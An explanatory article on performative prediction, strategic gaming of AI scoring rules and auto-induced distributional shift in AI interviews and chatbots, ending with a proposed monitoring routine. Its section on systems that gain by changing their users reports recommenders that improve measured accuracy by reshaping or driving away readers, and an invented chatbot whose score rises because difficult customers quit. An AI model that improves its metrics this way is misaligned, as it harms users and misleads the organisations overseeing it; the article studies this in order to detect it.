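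Nesta is also more cautious about its recent interviews than O'Connor's account might suggest. *Cost, comfort and confidence* analyses 198 interviews about home heating that an AI conducted over WhatsApp between October 2025 and February 2026. The researchers write that using an AI limited the depth and richness of the answers, and that they could not ensure it followed their question guide consistently. People who were wary of technology were the hardest to recruit, and those who did take part were probably less wary than the group they represented. The study had no comparison group interviewed by humans, so it can't show how much of the lost depth came from using an AI.

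Respondents who consult a chatbot may give answers that no longer describe their own views, which is a more serious problem for an evaluation than brief answers. NatCen, a British social research organisation, reports early findings that survey respondents use chatbots differently from search engines when looking for help with questions. If more respondents start consulting chatbots, a survey that was accurate last year could become less accurate even if its questions stay the same.

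### When an evaluation changes the answers it receives

Some changes are reactions to the evaluation itself. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) model these changes mathematically in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

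Let θ stand for a model's settings, such as the weights in a scoring rule, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once an organisation uses that model. A scoring rule trained on last year's interviews then meets answers that people have adapted to the rule. Organisations usually respond by retraining on the latest data:

θₜ₊₁ = the settings with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ)

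The loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The model has reached a stable point when retraining it on the data it produces leaves its settings unchanged.

Suppose an employer's AI asks applicants how many hours a week they practise a skill. Its model is a single number, θ, which is the predicted average answer. Applicants who answer below θ lose points. Once applicants learn this, their average answer becomes 10 + 0.5θ. The employer starts with θ = 0 and keeps resetting θ to the latest average. The table also shows what happens if applicants react more strongly.

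| Reset | New θ if the average is 10 + 0.5θ | New θ if the average is 10 + 1.2θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 |

With a coefficient of 0.5, each reset halves the distance to 20 hours, which a reset leaves unchanged because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. With a coefficient of 1.2, each rise is larger than the one before. The only value a reset would leave unchanged is −50 hours, and the resets move away from it. In reality, the rise would end when applicants could no longer credibly claim more hours.

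Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if:

ε < γ / β

- ε (epsilon) is the sensitivity of the data to the model. When the settings change by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε. The distance between two distributions is the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other.
- γ (gamma) is the minimum curvature of the loss. A high γ means that the loss rises steeply as the settings move away from the best ones.
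- β (beta) limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the settings or the data change.

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges if ε is below γ/β. In the example, the loss is the squared difference between an answer and θ, so γ and β are both 2 and the limit on ε is 1. If every applicant's answer shifts by the same amount, ε equals the sensitivity coefficient, so a sensitivity of 0.5 is below the limit and 1.2 is above it. At or above the limit, retraining may or may not converge.

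Retraining can also alternate forever between two predictions. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so retraining keeps switching the prediction between 0 and 1. A chatbot could get into a similar cycle if it asked more questions whenever it predicted short reports, and those questions led people to give long ones. After retraining, it would predict long reports and stop asking, and the reports would become short again.

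An organisation can estimate its own sensitivity by randomly assigning people to two versions of a model. Suppose applicants who face θ = 10 answer 15 on average, and those who face θ = 15 answer 17.5. The average answer rises by 2.5 when θ rises by 5, so the sensitivity is about 0.5. The estimate will be too low if applicants don't have time to learn about the version they face.

The theorem also assumes that the same model produces the same distribution whenever the organisation uses it. This assumption fails if people learn slowly or get used to AI for unrelated reasons. The paper's test was a simulation that combined real credit records with invented borrower reactions, so it doesn't show how strongly people react in real conversations.

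### Why a stable score can still be a poor measure

The employer's model settles at 20 hours and then predicts the average answer perfectly. But if applicants really practise for 10 hours, as they said before they had anything to gain, the model's estimate is twice the true figure. Only outside evidence, such as a practical test, can correct this error.

A stable model may not have the lowest loss. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose odds depend partly on the prediction. With one choice of numbers, a prediction of 75% heads is stable, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. Predicting 83% raises the true share only to 77%, but the average squared error falls slightly, from 0.188 to 0.183, because the coin is now more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, even though the prediction is further from the true odds.

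*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can settle on the model with the highest possible loss. It also describes a student who hears that they will probably do badly in an exam, stops studying and gets a low grade. The prediction comes true but makes the result worse. An evaluator who only checks predictions against later outcomes would miss that harm, which is one reason to keep some people outside the system for comparison.

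### Scoring rules that allow for gaming

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models gaming as a contest between two players. "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. "Contestant" can then change what Jury sees, and does so whenever the benefit of acceptance exceeds the cost of the change. In the paper's example, a school favours children from homes with many books, so parents buy books that nobody reads. Jury tries to choose a rule that will still be accurate after people respond to it.

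Suppose an employer wants applicants who can truthfully describe five relevant projects, and each applicant finds it worthwhile to invent up to two more. A pass mark of five would admit people with only three real projects. A pass mark of seven admits only those with at least five, because someone with four can reach only six. But applicants with five or six real projects now have to exaggerate to pass, and those who stay honest fail.

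This approach requires a good estimate of how much effort gaming takes. If a chatbot can invent ten convincing projects in a few seconds, no pass mark will separate the two groups. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on real review spam from a Brazilian social network and found that it beat a standard classifier even with a small amount of gaming and a rough estimate of the effort involved. But they modelled the spammers' reactions rather than observing them.

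Keeping the rule secret gives only temporary protection, because information can leak and people can infer the rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) analyses people who can't see a rule and have to estimate it from data, such as what happened to others. As more applicants compare results, their estimates should improve. An interview may therefore be easier to game in its third year than in its first, even if the employer has changed nothing.

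### Systems that gain by changing their users

A system's measured performance can also improve because its users have changed. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news recommendation service. The service can predict clicks more accurately by learning what readers like, or by making its readership more predictable, for instance by driving away people with unusual tastes.

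The researchers simulated a service that recommends articles. Showing an article increased a reader's interest in similar ones, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less often. The researchers compared ordinary training with a method that trained 20 recommenders side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. This selection made the recommenders more accurate, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

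Krueger and colleagues built the readers' reactions into the simulation, so it can't show how common the problem is. But companies select in a similar way when they test several chatbots and keep the one with the best score. In an invented example, a new version frustrates half of the customers who have difficult problems until they leave.

| Per 1,000 customers (invented) | Current version | New version |
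|---|---|---|
| Simple problems solved | 630 of 700 | 630 of 700 |
| Difficult problems solved | 120 of 300 | 60 of 150 who stay |
| Solved, among those who stay | 75% | 81% |
| Solved, among all who started | 75% | 69% |

A company that counted only finished conversations would choose the new version. Counting everyone who started a conversation prevents this mistake, but it still leaves out customers who gradually stop contacting the company.

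Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating recommenders among separate groups of readers, so that each recommender would benefit less from changes it had caused. This worked in two very simple tests but not in the news simulation.

The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) cites studies of performative effects outside simulations, including work on online search and on Wisconsin's public schools. For conversational AI, the best evidence still covers only single steps in the process. For example, Goergen and colleagues found that people present themselves as more analytical to an AI. Each organisation has to measure how strongly people react over repeated rounds of retraining.

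### A monitoring routine

This routine is a proposal, not an established standard. It combines a small randomised group maintained over time, a fixed set of outcome checks and a list of events that trigger a new validation.

#### The standing group

The organisation keeps randomly assigning a small share of people to the old method, such as an interview with a person, as long as that method is at least as safe as the new one. Comparing changes in the two groups helps to identify what caused them.

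| Human group | AI group | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes in the same way | Something outside the evaluation, such as a flu season |
| Steady | Changes | The AI, or how people respond to it |
| Changes | Steady | The human staff or their methods |

Suppose 200 urgent patients speak to a nurse each quarter and 5,000 to an AI, and about three-quarters of each group mention a warning sign. The measured difference between the groups would be uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. Adding more patients to the AI group would barely help, because the small nurse group limits the precision. Combining four quarters would reduce the uncertainty to about 3 points, but a sudden change would take longer to detect.

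An organisation with no human staff left can keep a small group of users on an unchanged version of the AI. If those users' behaviour changes, the new version is unlikely to be the cause, unless they also use it elsewhere.

#### Outcome checks

Every quarter, the organisation follows a random sample of AI conversations through to the outcome that matters, such as a diagnosis. The sample includes conversations with low scorers and with people who left early. The definitions have to stay the same each quarter, or the results won't be comparable.

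It also helps to score the same set of old conversations at each check. Because the conversations stay the same, any change in their scores must come from the raters or the automatic scorer.

Frequent checks produce false alarms. If nothing has changed and each check uses the usual 5% threshold, four independent checks a year have a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and twelve have a 46% chance. Checking a second sample before acting filters out most of them.

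Nesta already does part of this. Its AI interviewer flags answers that suggest someone may be at risk, and a person reviews them. Nesta tracks the share of flagged answers reviewed and has set up a monthly audit. The audit is about participants' safety, but the same schedule could include checks on whether the interviews are still accurate.

#### Events that trigger a new validation

Some events shouldn't wait for the next quarterly check.

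| Event | What to check |
|---|---|
| A new model or new instructions | Outcomes for a small random group before the full launch |
| A new interface, such as voice notes | The old and new interfaces, with people assigned at random |
| A new explanation of what the AI assesses | Whether answers shift toward the qualities it names |
| Leaked criteria or published coaching advice | Whether high scorers still do better |
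| A new group of users | Outcomes for that group separately |
| A new automatic scorer or new raters | The set of old conversations, scored again |
| Scores that rise while outcomes do not | Gaming, and who has stopped taking part |

Until the new results arrive, nobody knows whether the old correction still applies. A clinic could keep most patients on the previous version and have a nurse review the reports that the new version classes as non-urgent. An employer may have to wait a year to see how new staff perform, so it could rely on a practical test in the meantime.
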